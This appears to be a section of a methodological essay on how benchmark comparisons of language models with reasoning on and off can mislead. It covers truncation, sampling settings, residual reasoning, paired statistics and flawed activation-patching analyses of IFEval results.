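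ReasonIF can't compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one, because it scores the reasoning trace and an ordinary model has none. An empty trace would pass the checks for commas and word limits and fail the check for the disclaimer, but these results would be meaningless. Kwon and colleagues also excluded commercial models such as Claude because their interfaces did not provide the traces.

The benchmark does work for comparing two reasoning models. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples whose traces they had edited to follow the instructions. Its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, and its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%.

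### Running out of tokens

Testers limit how many tokens a model may write, and the limit usually covers both the reasoning trace and the final answer. If the limit is the same with reasoning on and off, the answer has less room when reasoning is on. If the trace uses up the whole limit, there is no answer to score. A low rate of this truncation can produce most of a gap in scores between the two modes.

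Suppose a model takes a 500-prompt benchmark in both modes, and with reasoning on it runs out of tokens on 20 prompts (4%).

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, of the 480 prompts with a finished trace | 384 | 375 |
| Passed, of the 20 prompts with a truncated trace | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 400 (80%) | 375 (75%) |

The model scores five points lower with reasoning, a gap of 25 prompts, and 16 of those 25 come from truncated reasoning traces. The other nine, only 1.8 points, come from prompts where the model finished its reasoning. A reader who saw only the totals would probably conclude that reasoning makes the model noticeably worse at following instructions.

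More generally, if a share $t$ of the traces is truncated and the model would have passed a share $q$ of those prompts with enough room, truncation lowers the score by

$$\text{loss} = t \times q .$$

The loss can't exceed $t$, which is four points here. The results with reasoning off suggest a $q$ of about 0.8, which gives a loss of about 3.2 points, but the only way to find the true value is to rerun the 20 prompts with a higher limit.

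Dropping the truncated prompts from only the reasoning score can bias the comparison, because prompts that cause very long traces are often hard and the other score would still include them. Suppose the model with reasoning off had passed just six of the 20 truncated prompts, for a total of 390 out of 500, or 78.0%. Dropping those 20 prompts from the reasoning score would raise it to 375 out of 480, or 78.1%. The two modes would look equal, even though the model passed nine more of the same 480 prompts with reasoning off.

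Truncated reasoning traces don't always count as failures. According to NVIDIA's *Reasoning Cleanup*, the company's software keeps an unfinished trace in the output by default. Qwen's sample code similarly treats the entire output as the answer if it finds no marker for the end of the reasoning. The scoring program then checks the unfinished reasoning against the user's constraints. The reasoning will usually fail, but it may well satisfy a constraint such as "at least 300 words", and then the truncation goes unnoticed.

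Truncation rates on instruction-following benchmarks are hard to find, but the 9.1% rate in Ghoshal and colleagues' coding study gives some idea of the possible scale. Truncation rates are easy to collect, since NVIDIA's log entries already show whether each trace finished.

But a finished trace doesn't guarantee a complete answer. If the limit is 4,096 tokens and the trace takes 3,800, the model has room for an answer of about 220 words. Our 300-word summary would stop in the middle of a sentence, even though the trace would be logged as finished. Testers therefore also need to record whether the whole output hit the limit.

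Default output limits can be much lower than a developer recommends. For Qwen3-8B, Qwen recommends an output length of 32,768 tokens for most requests and 38,912 for competition problems in mathematics and programming. NVIDIA's tutorial for reasoning models, *Remove Reasoning Traces*, also uses 32,768, but NVIDIA's software sets a default of 4,096 for IFBench, one eighth of that length. Whether the lower limit matters depends on how much the model writes for IFBench prompts, which a tester should check when turning reasoning on and keeping the default.

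If a product has the same limit as the test, its users will also get no answer, so the failures are real. They count toward the total effect of reasoning at that limit, but they are not evidence that reasoning makes a model use commas when told not to.

### Sampling settings

A model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

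Lowering the temperature $T$ makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Greedy decoding, the limit as $T$ approaches 0, always picks the most likely token. Testers often like it because it makes a run repeatable and using it in both modes looks fair. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens, keeping only the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

Qwen recommends different settings for the two modes of Qwen3-8B.

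| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Greedy decoding | advises against it | no warning |

Qwen warns that greedy decoding with reasoning on "can lead to performance degradation and endless repetitions", and gives the same advice in its general documentation. A trace that repeats endlessly will hit the token limit, so a poor sampling setting can show up as truncation. Using greedy decoding in both modes may therefore lower only the score with reasoning on. Qwen gives no figures, so the size of the loss is unknown.

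NVIDIA's default temperature for IFBench is 0.01, which is practically equivalent to greedy decoding. If two tokens have probabilities of 50% and 40% at a temperature of 1, the odds in favor of the first at 0.01 are $(0.5/0.4)^{100}$, or about five billion to one. A tester who ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and kept the IFBench defaults would go against Qwen's advice on both temperature and output length.

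Using each mode's recommended settings avoids this problem but introduces a smaller one, because the two modes then differ in temperature and top-p as well as in reasoning. A tester can check whether that matters by running both modes under both sets of settings, which takes four runs. If the gap between the modes is about the same under both sets, the settings didn't cause it. If the gap changes a lot, no single number describes the effect of reasoning, as with the interactions discussed earlier.

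Repetition penalties can make it harder for a model to follow instructions that require repeating a word, such as using "sneaker" ten times. To stop endless repetition, Qwen suggests a presence penalty of between 0 and 2, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared in the output. With a penalty of 1.5 and a temperature of 1, the odds of a used token against an unused one fall by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. The reasoning trace normally counts as output too, so a keyword that appears in the trace would carry the penalty from the start of the answer. A tester who added the penalty only with reasoning on, to prevent loops, would make keyword constraints harder to meet in that mode alone.

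The user PhilippeEiffel pointed out in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* that Qwen's page for a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gives conflicting parameter recommendations. One of them, for reasoning tasks with the reasoning mode off, includes a presence penalty of 1.5. Testers who follow different parts of the page could get different scores from the same weights.

### Reasoning that continues after it is switched off

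Even a perfectly scored comparison needs a control condition without reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how close six models come to answering without reasoning when it is turned off. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. Gemini had no true off setting, so the researchers ran it at its lowest setting, "minimal".

A judge model, GPT-5.5, decided whether any visible text before the final answer in each response contained an explicit inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Restating the question or asserting an answer didn't count. The judge saw only the question and this text, not the model's name, its settings or whether the answer was right. The table shows the share of responses with visible inference, first with reasoning off and then with an added instruction to answer directly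 without any reasoning.

| Questions | Reasoning off | Off, plus the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

The judge seems reliable. On a sample of 600 responses, five human annotators agreed with it 98.8% of the time on average.

The three kinds of question came from different benchmarks, so the increase might have reflected the subject matter. To check, Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same numerical questions in three formats. Visible inference appeared in 36.9% of responses when the model had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 87.0% when it chose from a list and 90.1% when it had to produce the number. The answer format therefore matters, though for these questions most of the difference was between yes-or-no and the other two formats.

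Lei and colleagues show that the switch can remove the trace without removing the reasoning, but their figures can't be applied directly to IFEval, which they didn't test. Their open-ended questions were all mathematics problems, where writing out some steps is natural, while a haiku may need none. The measure would also be hard to use on many IFEval prompts, such as a request to argue that Nike makes better sneakers than Prada, because there the inference is the answer the user asked for. A single short step is enough to count, so 99.69% doesn't mean that the models wrote anything as long as a normal trace.

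Models without a reasoning switch can have the same problem. *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens* (Marie, 2026) describes how several models sold as ordinary "Instruct" models became surprisingly good at competition mathematics in late 2025. Marie found that they were writing thousands of tokens of self-questioning and partial attempts before they answered. One of them, Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, scored nearly 30 points higher than the original Qwen3 with reasoning off. Marie recommends reporting token counts alongside accuracy, which would also help with instruction-following scores.

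Reasoning in the control condition usually makes the measured effect of reasoning too small. Let $\delta$ be the effect of a full trace compared with no reasoning at all. Suppose the control model still reasons on a share $s$ of the prompts, and that on those prompts this has a fraction $f$ of a full trace's effect. Then, if the effect is similar across prompts,

$$\text{measured effect} = \delta\,(1 - s f).$$

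If a full trace adds eight points and the control model reasons on half the prompts with half the benefit, the test will show a gain of six points. If the control model reasons on every prompt with half the benefit, the measured gain will be four points. A harmful effect would also look smaller than it is. The developer's older model may therefore already get some of the benefit of reasoning, in which case reasoning accounts for less of the published gap than the labels suggest.

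There are exceptions, since a little reasoning might help while a long trace hurts. If, compared with no reasoning, a few sentences raise the score by three points and a full trace lowers it by four, a test that compares the two will show a loss of seven, which overstates the harm of the full trace.

Instruction-following benchmarks score any working that appears in the final answer. A model told to answer in under 50 words may comply with reasoning on, when the working goes into the trace, but write 80 words with reasoning off, when the working goes into the answer. Software that strips out reasoning before scoring can't remove this working, because no markers surround it. The failure is real, since the user sees all 80 words, but reasoning looks helpful partly because it moves the working into the trace, which the benchmark doesn't score.

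Trying to stop a model from reasoning creates its own problems. Lei and colleagues found that telling models to answer without reasoning lowered accuracy on the open-ended questions by about 15 points, averaged over the five models whose reasoning can be fully turned off. A stronger method was to write the opening words of the answer and let the model continue. Some responses still explained or revised the answer afterward, and when only the first answer was counted, the average accuracy of four models fell from 83.8% to 32.8%.

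The instruction also gives the model an extra requirement to follow, as a request to think step by step does. A tester who wants to know what happens when users turn reasoning off should therefore leave the control unchanged and report how much visible reasoning its responses contain.

### Different companies, different settings

The labels "on" and "off" are even less informative when models come from several companies. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) ran five models on 100 moral dilemmas, with three responses per dilemma in each mode. Madur aimed to compare no reasoning with the lightest reasoning each company offered. The last column shows how often the majority verdict changed between the modes.

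| Model | Lower setting | Higher setting | Average reasoning tokens at the higher setting | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | on, budget of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | none | medium | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | minimal | low | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | off | on | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | off | on | 2,639 | 9% |

Qwen3.5 used 80 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude, although both were nominally using light reasoning. Claude's verdicts may look stable because reasoning has little effect on them, or because 33 tokens is barely any reasoning. The two Gemini conditions both include some reasoning, so Gemini's 1% measures a different contrast from the other models' figures. Madur acknowledges this and chose Gemini 3 Flash because the larger Gemini model had no "minimal" setting. GPT-5.5 ran at "medium", which is probably not the lightest level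 available.

The sampling settings also differed. Madur ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 at a temperature of zero, but used the default for the other two. Anthropic doesn't allow a temperature of zero with extended thinking, so a tester couldn't have used greedy decoding for all five models. Qwen had advised against greedy decoding when Qwen3 is reasoning, and using it with Qwen3.5 may have lengthened that model's traces.

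All the models also had to give two or three sentences of reasoning in both modes. The prompt asked for the verdict first, which probably limited how much those sentences could influence it. Some of the changed verdicts are probably noise, since repeated runs at a single setting disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 dilemmas.

Comparisons within one model are still valid, as long as readers know which two settings are being compared. The problem arises when readers rank the companies by how much reasoning changes their models. An instruction-following table that listed five models under "reasoning on" would have the same problem. Its token counts would differ from these, because they depend on the task, but including them in a column would let readers see whether the models had done comparable amounts of reasoning.

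## The same model with reasoning switched on and off

If the imaginary developer's new model has a reasoning switch, the developer can run the same weights on the same benchmark with reasoning on and off. Suppose the model scores 80 with reasoning and 75 without. Reasoning then adds five points to this model's score. Both runs use a model trained with the new method, so the developer still needs the older model's scores to estimate the method's effect.

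When the same model runs with reasoning on and off, both runs share its size, architecture and training history, so none of these can explain a difference between them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, a study of emotional support, could therefore rely on these comparisons when it retracted its claim that reasoning does harm. Switching reasoning on changed the score by +0.17 on average (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.57), so the reasoning trace can't have caused the two-point gap between separately trained models.

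The two modes still differ in more than reasoning. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) note in *SyntaxBench* that they also differ in chat template, output length and, for some models, training. In Qwen3, for example, the template adds an empty trace after the user's request when reasoning is off, and adds nothing when it is on. Larni, Nahed and colleagues therefore treat the switch as a choice that users face, not as a controlled experiment on the trace. Models also sometimes reason with the switch off. Lei and colleagues found visible inference in 49% of Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice answers in that mode, and *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports implicit reasoning in Qwen3-8B's answers.

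### Small changes in the score, many changed prompts

Senthil Kumar ran five Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four Hunyuan models from Tencent on IFEval's 541 prompts. All nine used greedy decoding, and a program removed the reasoning traces before scoring. On prompt-level strict accuracy, every Qwen3 model scored lower with reasoning on, by 0.55 to 3.52 points. Three Hunyuan models gained 1.48 to 3.33 points, and Hunyuan-7B stayed level.

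The total scores changed little, but between 10% and 24% of the prompts passed in one mode and failed in the other. Hunyuan-7B scored 63.40% in both modes even though almost a quarter of its prompts had a different result, so its total score does not show the effect of switching reasoning on or off.

The flips are also what decides whether a change in the score could be chance. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, ignores every prompt with the same result in both modes. If reasoning had no effect on average, a flip would be as likely to help as to hurt. With $b$ prompts helped and $c$ hurt, the test statistic is

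$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. For Qwen3-1.7B, the published percentages work out to about 45 prompts helped and 64 hurt, so the statistic is 19² / 109, or 3.3, and the p-value is about 0.07.

The counts in the table are the percentages from Senthil Kumar's paper multiplied by 541 and rounded, and the p-values come from applying the formula to those counts. The paper itself doesn't report the counts or p-values.

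| Model | Off | On | Helped | Hurt | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | 45 | 64 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | 30 | 43 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | 28 | 35 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | 26 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | 25 | 37 | 0.13 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06 | 49.72 | 71 | 61 | 0.38 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | 68 | 49 | 0.08 |
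| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 64 | 63 | 0.93 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98 | 72.46 | 56 | 46 | 0.32 |

(For the Hunyuan models, the published flip rates and the published scores disagree by one or two prompts, which doesn't affect any conclusion.)

No individual model has a statistically significant change. Pooling the results of the five Qwen3 models gives 154 prompts helped and 208 hurt, with a p-value of about 0.005, but this treats the models as independent when they are related and answered the same prompts. A small average loss for Qwen3 in these runs is likely, though the evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests.

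Pairing the two Qwen3-1.7B runs reduces the margin of error on their difference from about 5.8 points, the figure for independent samples, to about 3.8. Still, one pass through IFEval in each mode can't reliably detect a two-point effect. To be significant, the net change has to exceed about $1.96\sqrt{b+c}$ prompts, where $b+c$ is the number of prompts that flip. That is 2.7 percentage points when 10% of prompts flip and 3.8 when 20% do.

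A prompt can flip by chance, even if reasoning has no effect. If a fifth of the prompts are toss-ups, which the model passes half the time in either mode, half of those would differ between any two runs, so 10% of all prompts would flip. To find out how many flips come from reasoning, a tester would sample each mode at least twice and subtract the rate at which results differ between runs of the same mode. Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 runs with two other random seeds, and the effect of switching reasoning on varied by at most 0.55 points. But the runs used greedy decoding, which makes no random choices, so this checks little more than whether the computation is repeatable.

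### Qwen's own scores have the opposite sign

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the developers' scores for eight models with reasoning on and off, using the same benchmark and metric. All eight do better with reasoning on.

| Model | Off | On | Change | Change in Senthil Kumar's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5 | 59.2 | +4.7 | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.2 | 72.5 | +4.3 | −3.5 |
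| Qwen3-4B | 81.2 | 81.9 | +0.7 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 85.0 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.8 | 85.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.7 | 86.5 | +2.8 | |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.2 | 85.0 | +1.8 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 83.2 | 83.4 | +0.2 | |

Many of these gains are small (0.2 points is a single prompt), but each set of results is consistent, and the two sets disagree. The scores themselves differ even more than the changes do. Senthil Kumar's are about 6 to 8 points lower than Qwen's with reasoning off, and 9 to 14 points lower with it on. So something about how the two teams ran the test affects the scores more than switching reasoning on or off does, especially when reasoning is on.

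Some of the differences are known. Yang and colleagues used Qwen's recommended sampling settings and allowed 32,768 tokens. Qwen advises against greedy decoding with reasoning on. Their set-up wasn't neutral either, because on IFEval they applied a presence penalty of 1.5 only with reasoning off. The penalty makes keyword constraints harder to meet, so it may have slightly favoured reasoning.

Unfinished traces may explain part of the rest. Senthil Kumar's study tested five Qwen3 models on 834 constraints each, or 4,170 in total, but according to an appendix only 3,868 had a valid trace. The paper doesn't explain the other 302, about 7%. In some of them the model may have repeated itself until it hit the token limit. The paper's clean-up rule for its later experiments deletes the text between an opening and a closing marker, so it would leave an unclosed trace in place, and IFEval's programs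 would check the trace as if it were the answer. Qwen3-1.7B's whole loss is 19 prompts, so unclosed traces on 19 prompts that it could have passed would account for all of it. This is a guess, and it can't explain why the scores with reasoning off are lower too, but counting the unclosed traces would settle it quickly.

Training also affects the result of the comparison. Yang and colleagues scored Qwen3-32B at three points in its development:

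| After | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 73.0 | no off mode yet |
| Fine-tuning that added the off mode | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| General reinforcement learning | 85.0 | 83.2 |

In the fine-tuning stage, the examples for the off mode included instruction-following tasks, and the examples for the on mode answered earlier questions in mathematics, code, logic and science. The general stage then rewarded the model for obeying instructions about content, format and length. Switching reasoning on had no effect after the fine-tuning stage and added 1.8 points after the general stage. That change is only about ten prompts, but it illustrates a general limit of same-weights comparisons, which measure the effect of reasoning at one point in one model's training. More training in either mode can change that effect.

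NVIDIA's figures imply much larger gains on IFBench for two newer models, 10.5 points for Bolt and 24.6 for Qwen3.5-4B. Perhaps reasoning helps more with rules a model wasn't trained on, but the models and the test both differ here, so that explanation is untested.

### Which constraints gain and which lose

Since so many prompts flip while the totals barely move, Senthil Kumar looked at IFEval's 25 constraint types one by one. Scores on nine types were consistently lower with reasoning across the Qwen3 sizes. These types require all capitals, all lower case, no commas, quotation marks around the answer, a fixed closing phrase, a repeat of the request, two separated responses, a postscript, or a specified language. Senthil Kumar labelled them Precision, because a single stray character can break most of these rules.

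Five other types improved or held steady and seemed to need an overall plan, so they became the Planning group: total word count, letter frequency, the number of highlighted sections, the number of placeholders, and the first word of a given paragraph. The other 11 types did not consistently improve or worsen, so they became the Neutral group.

The Qwen3 results can't be evidence that reasoning hurts Precision constraints, because constraints were assigned to that group if reasoning hurt them in Qwen3. Any 25 noisy numbers sorted this way would produce a "negative" group with a negative average. Senthil Kumar acknowledges this and calls the grouping post hoc. The real test was to apply the same labels to Hunyuan, whose results weren't used in the sorting.

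| Change with reasoning on | Hunyuan-1.8B | Hunyuan-4B | Hunyuan-7B | Hunyuan-A13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +20.1 | +16.0 | +10.6 | +16.1 |
| Precision | −9.6 | −5.3 | −9.2 | −7.4 |
| Neutral | +4.1 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

The study's best result is that all four models gain on Planning and lose on Precision, with large effects. These opposing changes explain how a model can stay level overall while a quarter of its prompts flip. The four models belong to one family and answered the same prompts, so they count as fewer than four independent confirmations, but chance is unlikely to have produced the direction of all eight changes.

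If the pattern is real, whether reasoning helps or hurts a model's overall score depends on the benchmark's mix of constraints. With reasoning on, the Hunyuan models gain an average of 15.7 points on Planning and lose an average of 7.9 on Precision. On a benchmark with only these two kinds of constraint, weighted by their share, reasoning would help overall if more than about a third were Planning constraints and hurt if fewer were. Two teams could therefore test the same model on different benchmarks and correctly report opposite effects.

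I would trust the pattern of results more than the names of the groups. Counting sentences, paragraphs, bullet points and keywords requires a model to keep track of the whole answer, which fits the definition of Planning, but all four types are in the Neutral group because reasoning had no stable effect on them. Yang and colleagues also report a result that doesn't fit well with the idea that reasoning helps a model plan the length of its answer. On Qwen's internal test of hitting a target length in creative writing, Qwen3-32B scores 73.5 with reasoning and 87.3 without. A rule such as "at least 300 words" is easier, since a model can meet it just by writing more.

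Unclosed traces would also produce much the same pattern, because a trace scored as an answer fails nearly every Precision constraint but easily meets a minimum word count. If 7% of the Precision answers were unclosed traces, and 80% of those would otherwise have passed, the group would lose about six points from this alone. The Hunyuan results don't rule this out, because that model's responses went through the same test procedure.

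### Matching answers by length

Reasoning lowers the pooled Precision pass rate of the five Qwen3 models by 8.5 points. Senthil Kumar considered whether this happens because the models write longer final answers with reasoning on, which leaves more places for a stray comma. To check, Senthil Kumar recalculated the changes using only pairs in which the on and off answers had similar word counts.

| Allowed difference in length | Pairs kept | Planning | Precision | Neutral |
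|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 | +1.9 |

Most of the Precision loss disappears, while the Planning gain barely changes. Senthil Kumar concludes that length accounts for much of the loss but not all of it.

Keeping only the pairs with similar lengths can mislead, because reasoning affects the length of the answer and the filter therefore selects on something that happened after the switch. Suppose that on ten constraints out of 100, reasoning leads the model to open with a friendly introduction in lower case, which breaks an all-capitals rule and makes the answer 40% longer. Reasoning has no effect on the other 90. The loss is ten points in the full data and zero in the matched pairs, which wrongly suggests that length caused every failure. A longer answer entirely in capitals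 would have passed. The introduction caused both the failures and the extra length, and matching removed exactly the pairs where it appeared.

The same selection can bias the result in the other direction. If reasoning helps a model reach a minimum word count by making it write more, matching removes many of the pairs in which it helped. Senthil Kumar acknowledges that the retained pairs leave out the cases where reasoning changed the length most, and presents the analysis as a robustness check, not a causal estimate. The strictest rule also leaves a fairly small sample, about 1,000 of the 4,170 pairs across all three groups, so the increase in the Precision loss from 1.6 to 2.3 points probably means nothing.

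Qwen3-1.7B's median answer is 16 words longer with reasoning, but its mean answer is 67 words longer. In the four larger models, the median falls slightly while the mean still rises. So a few very long answers pull up the mean. A dozen unclosed reasoning traces of 3,000 words each, counted as answers, would be enough to raise the 1.7B model's mean by 67 words. Matching would remove all the very long answers, whatever caused them, so the matched losses of about two points are less likely to depend on them.

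A safer check is to sort the prompts by the length of the answer with reasoning off, since turning reasoning on can't affect that length. Senthil Kumar did this too, and found that Planning mostly gained and Precision mostly lost at every length. The pattern therefore isn't limited to short or long answers, but it's still unclear whether the extra words cause the failures. A tester could investigate this by giving both modes the same explicit length limit and seeing whether the Precision loss shrinks.

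### Whether the traces mention the rule

A model might break a rule because it never considered the rule, or because it considered the rule but failed to follow it. Senthil Kumar split each Qwen3 trace into overlapping passages and used a small search model, trained to match queries with relevant text, to score how closely each passage related to the constraint. The trace's relevance was the highest score among its passages.

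Relevance predicted passing poorly. The correlation was about 0.15 for Neutral constraints, 0.02 for Planning and −0.05 for Precision, and even 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation. The Precision result depends on the measure, since a simpler similarity score gave a positive correlation of 0.21. Senthil Kumar reads the Planning result as an "execution gap", in which the trace addresses the rule but the answer doesn't follow it.

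One of the two printed examples fits this well. Asked for two poems of at least 300 words in total, Qwen3-1.7B planned 150 words for each, wrote 247 altogether, and added "(Word count: 300)" at the end. In the other, Qwen3-4B had to write an employee evaluation rubric using the letter "i" fewer than six times. The model counted carefully, announced a total of five, and used the letter 69 times. But here the plan itself was wrong, since the model claimed in its trace that "Teamwork" contains an "i" and included only the headings in its final tally. The answer followed the trace fairly closely, so this looks more like bad reasoning than a failure to act on good reasoning. A relevance score doesn't distinguish between these two failures, because a passage full of miscounted letters is still highly relevant to a rule about letters.

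### Activation patching

The last experiment in Senthil Kumar's study examines what happens inside the models. Before writing anything, a model processes the prompt by calculating internal values, called activations, for every token in every layer. Activation patching copies some of these values from one run into another to see whether the outcome changes.

Senthil Kumar studied 156 Precision flips in which a model met a constraint with reasoning off and broke it with reasoning on. For each flip, Senthil Kumar recorded the model's activations while it processed the prompt with reasoning off, then restarted the reasoning-on run with one component's activations in one layer replaced by the recorded ones. The model wrote a complete new response, and if that response met the constraint, the patch had "restored" it. The procedure covered every layer in four Qwen3 sizes. For 59 Planning flips,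 Senthil Kumar copied activations in the other direction, from a successful reasoning-on run into a failed reasoning-off run.

The table gives the average share of flips restored. Attention draws on other tokens, while the MLP processes each token separately.

| Model | Precision: attention | Precision: MLP | Precision: whole layer | Planning: attention | Planning: MLP | Planning: whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
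| 1.7B | 31.4 | 31.9 | 31.3 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.2 |
| 4B | 58.3 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 8B | 37.4 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
| 14B | 43.5 | 43.4 | 44.4 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

Precision flips are easier to restore at every size. Senthil Kumar suggests that the information needed for Precision constraints is already present once the model has read the prompt, while the benefit for Planning depends more on work done in the trace. The patches touch only the prompt, so they can't directly test the claim about Planning. The two groups also contain opposite failures, so a Precision patch reruns the model with reasoning on, while a Planning patch reruns it with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the model writes a whole new trace, which has many chances to lead to a different answer. Senthil Kumar notes this asymmetry, which could produce the difference even if the type of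 constraint had no effect.

A more basic problem is that, if the experiment ran as described, each patch replaced activations with identical ones, apart from rounding. According to the templates printed in the paper, the off prompt is the same as the on prompt except for the empty trace at the very end, and the patches cover only the positions that both prompts share. In a model like Qwen3, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Every shared token has the same text before it in both modes, so its activations should also be the same.

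The results look like what such a patch would produce. Replacing one component works as well as replacing a whole layer, and early layers work about as well as late ones. Among the flips that at least one patch restored, more than three-quarters of all patches worked, so the content of the patch seems to have made little difference. Simply running the model again probably restored the constraint. Under greedy decoding, a tiny rounding difference can change a close choice between two words and send the rest of the response in a different direction. Some setting may also have differed between the original and patched runs. Rerunning each failure without a patch and counting how many now pass would show whether the patches mattered.

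If this reading is right, the experiment accidentally measured how stable the flips are, which is more useful. About 41% of the sampled Precision flips and 23% of the Planning flips disappeared when the model tried again in the same mode, based on a combination of the paper's figures. Roughly a third of the flips that look like effects of reasoning may therefore come from prompts where the model's result varies between attempts even in the same mode.

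### Other benchmarks

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests instructions that go against a model's habits. Its 1,012 questions are half in English and half in Chinese. One asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, with no lists and no paragraph breaks. Another asks ten easy questions and requires the model to get exactly five right. Judge models score the answers, and after tuning they agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

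Qwen3 models consistently did better with reasoning on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves models with a preference for ordinary responses, and that reasoning gives them a chance to detect it. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 also did best with reasoning on. Its automatic mode, in which the model chooses whether to reason, did worse on the Chinese questions than having reasoning off.

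Their main results show why the type of instruction matters, although they compare separately released reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B, which also differ in training. On the English questions, the reasoning version scores 58.4 and the non-reasoning version 21.9 when the task is to give wrong answers on purpose. When the question contains a mistake that the model should point out, such as a multiple-choice problem with no correct option, the reasoning version scores 5.9 and the non-reasoning version 34.8. The reasoning version's overall lead of 14 points combines a large advantage with a large disadvantage, much as IFEval's totals do.

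SyntaxBench has a more precise comparison, in which Larni and colleagues ran the modes on identical inputs and applied McNemar's test. The models answered simple questions about strings of letters, such as whether a string is a palindrome. These questions have a correct answer, so they test accuracy more than compliance. Here is the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B on 800 strings, with zero, one or four worked examples in the prompt.

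| Examples in the prompt | Off | On | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9 | 95.5 | +3.6 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 81.9 | −8.0 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 88.6 | −6.6 |

With the same weights and the same strings, reasoning helps when the prompt has no examples and hurts when it has some. The four-example result is highly significant. The published accuracies and odds ratio are consistent with 55 strings that the model got right only with reasoning off and 2 that it got right only with reasoning on. Qwen3-8B had 63 such flips on IFEval, close to the 57 here, but they split 28 to 35. Whether reasoning has a consistent effect therefore depends on how one-sided the flips are, not on how many there are. Nearly all of the loss comes from the model wrongly rejecting more real palindromes, on which its accuracy falls from 90.8% to 77.3%.

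On four of the tasks, Gemma4-31B was already close to perfect without reasoning and scored about the same with it. Larni and colleagues also present DeepSeek-R1 as a model that benefits from reasoning. With four examples, it picked out the longest of several strings 99.8% of the time in its "thinking" configuration and 43.3% in the other. But the model reasons in both configurations, and the second only stops recording the trace, so the 56-point gap wasn't caused by the presence or absence of reasoning.

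## How authors and reviewers interpret the differences

The imaginary developer's new model scores 80 with reasoning, and the older model scores 74 without it. The six-point difference has at least four possible explanations. Reasoning may have changed the answers, training the model to reason may have changed how it behaves, the test setup may have distorted the scores, or the new method may have improved instruction-following.

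### What each explanation predicts

The best evidence that reasoning itself matters comes from runs that keep the weights the same. Senthil Kumar found that results flipped on 10% to 24% of prompts when a model switched to reasoning, and that the gains and losses fell on the same groups of constraints in two model families.

The case that training causes the gap is strongest where the gap remains after the reasoning trace is removed. Zhao and colleagues stopped four reasoning models from reasoning, and all four still scored 27 to 40 points below their parent models on IFEval. In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang et al. (2026) merged an instruction-tuned model into a reasoning model, combining the two sets of weights without further training. The merged models followed instructions substantially better on four benchmarks and kept the format of their reasoning. So the original models weren't held back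 merely by producing a trace, although merging may also have changed what they wrote in it.

The test setup is a plausible explanation for the differences, because two teams tested five of the same models and got opposite results. Qwen found that reasoning raised the IFEval scores of all its Qwen3 models, while Senthil Kumar found that it lowered the scores of those five.

The developer's method could also explain its model's lead. NVIDIA's Bolt beats Qwen3.5-4B on IFBench whether both models reason or neither does, so reasoning can't be the only source of Bolt's lead. If the developer's model also led in both settings, and led most on the constraints the method targets, the method would be the natural explanation.

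| Explanation | Both models with reasoning off | Longer traces for the same prompts | Scores split by constraint type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning changes compliance | Gap closes | Gap changes with length | Gains where planning helps, losses where one slip fails the check |
| Training to reason changes compliance | Gap remains | Little change | Largest changes on constraints that the training practised or neglected |
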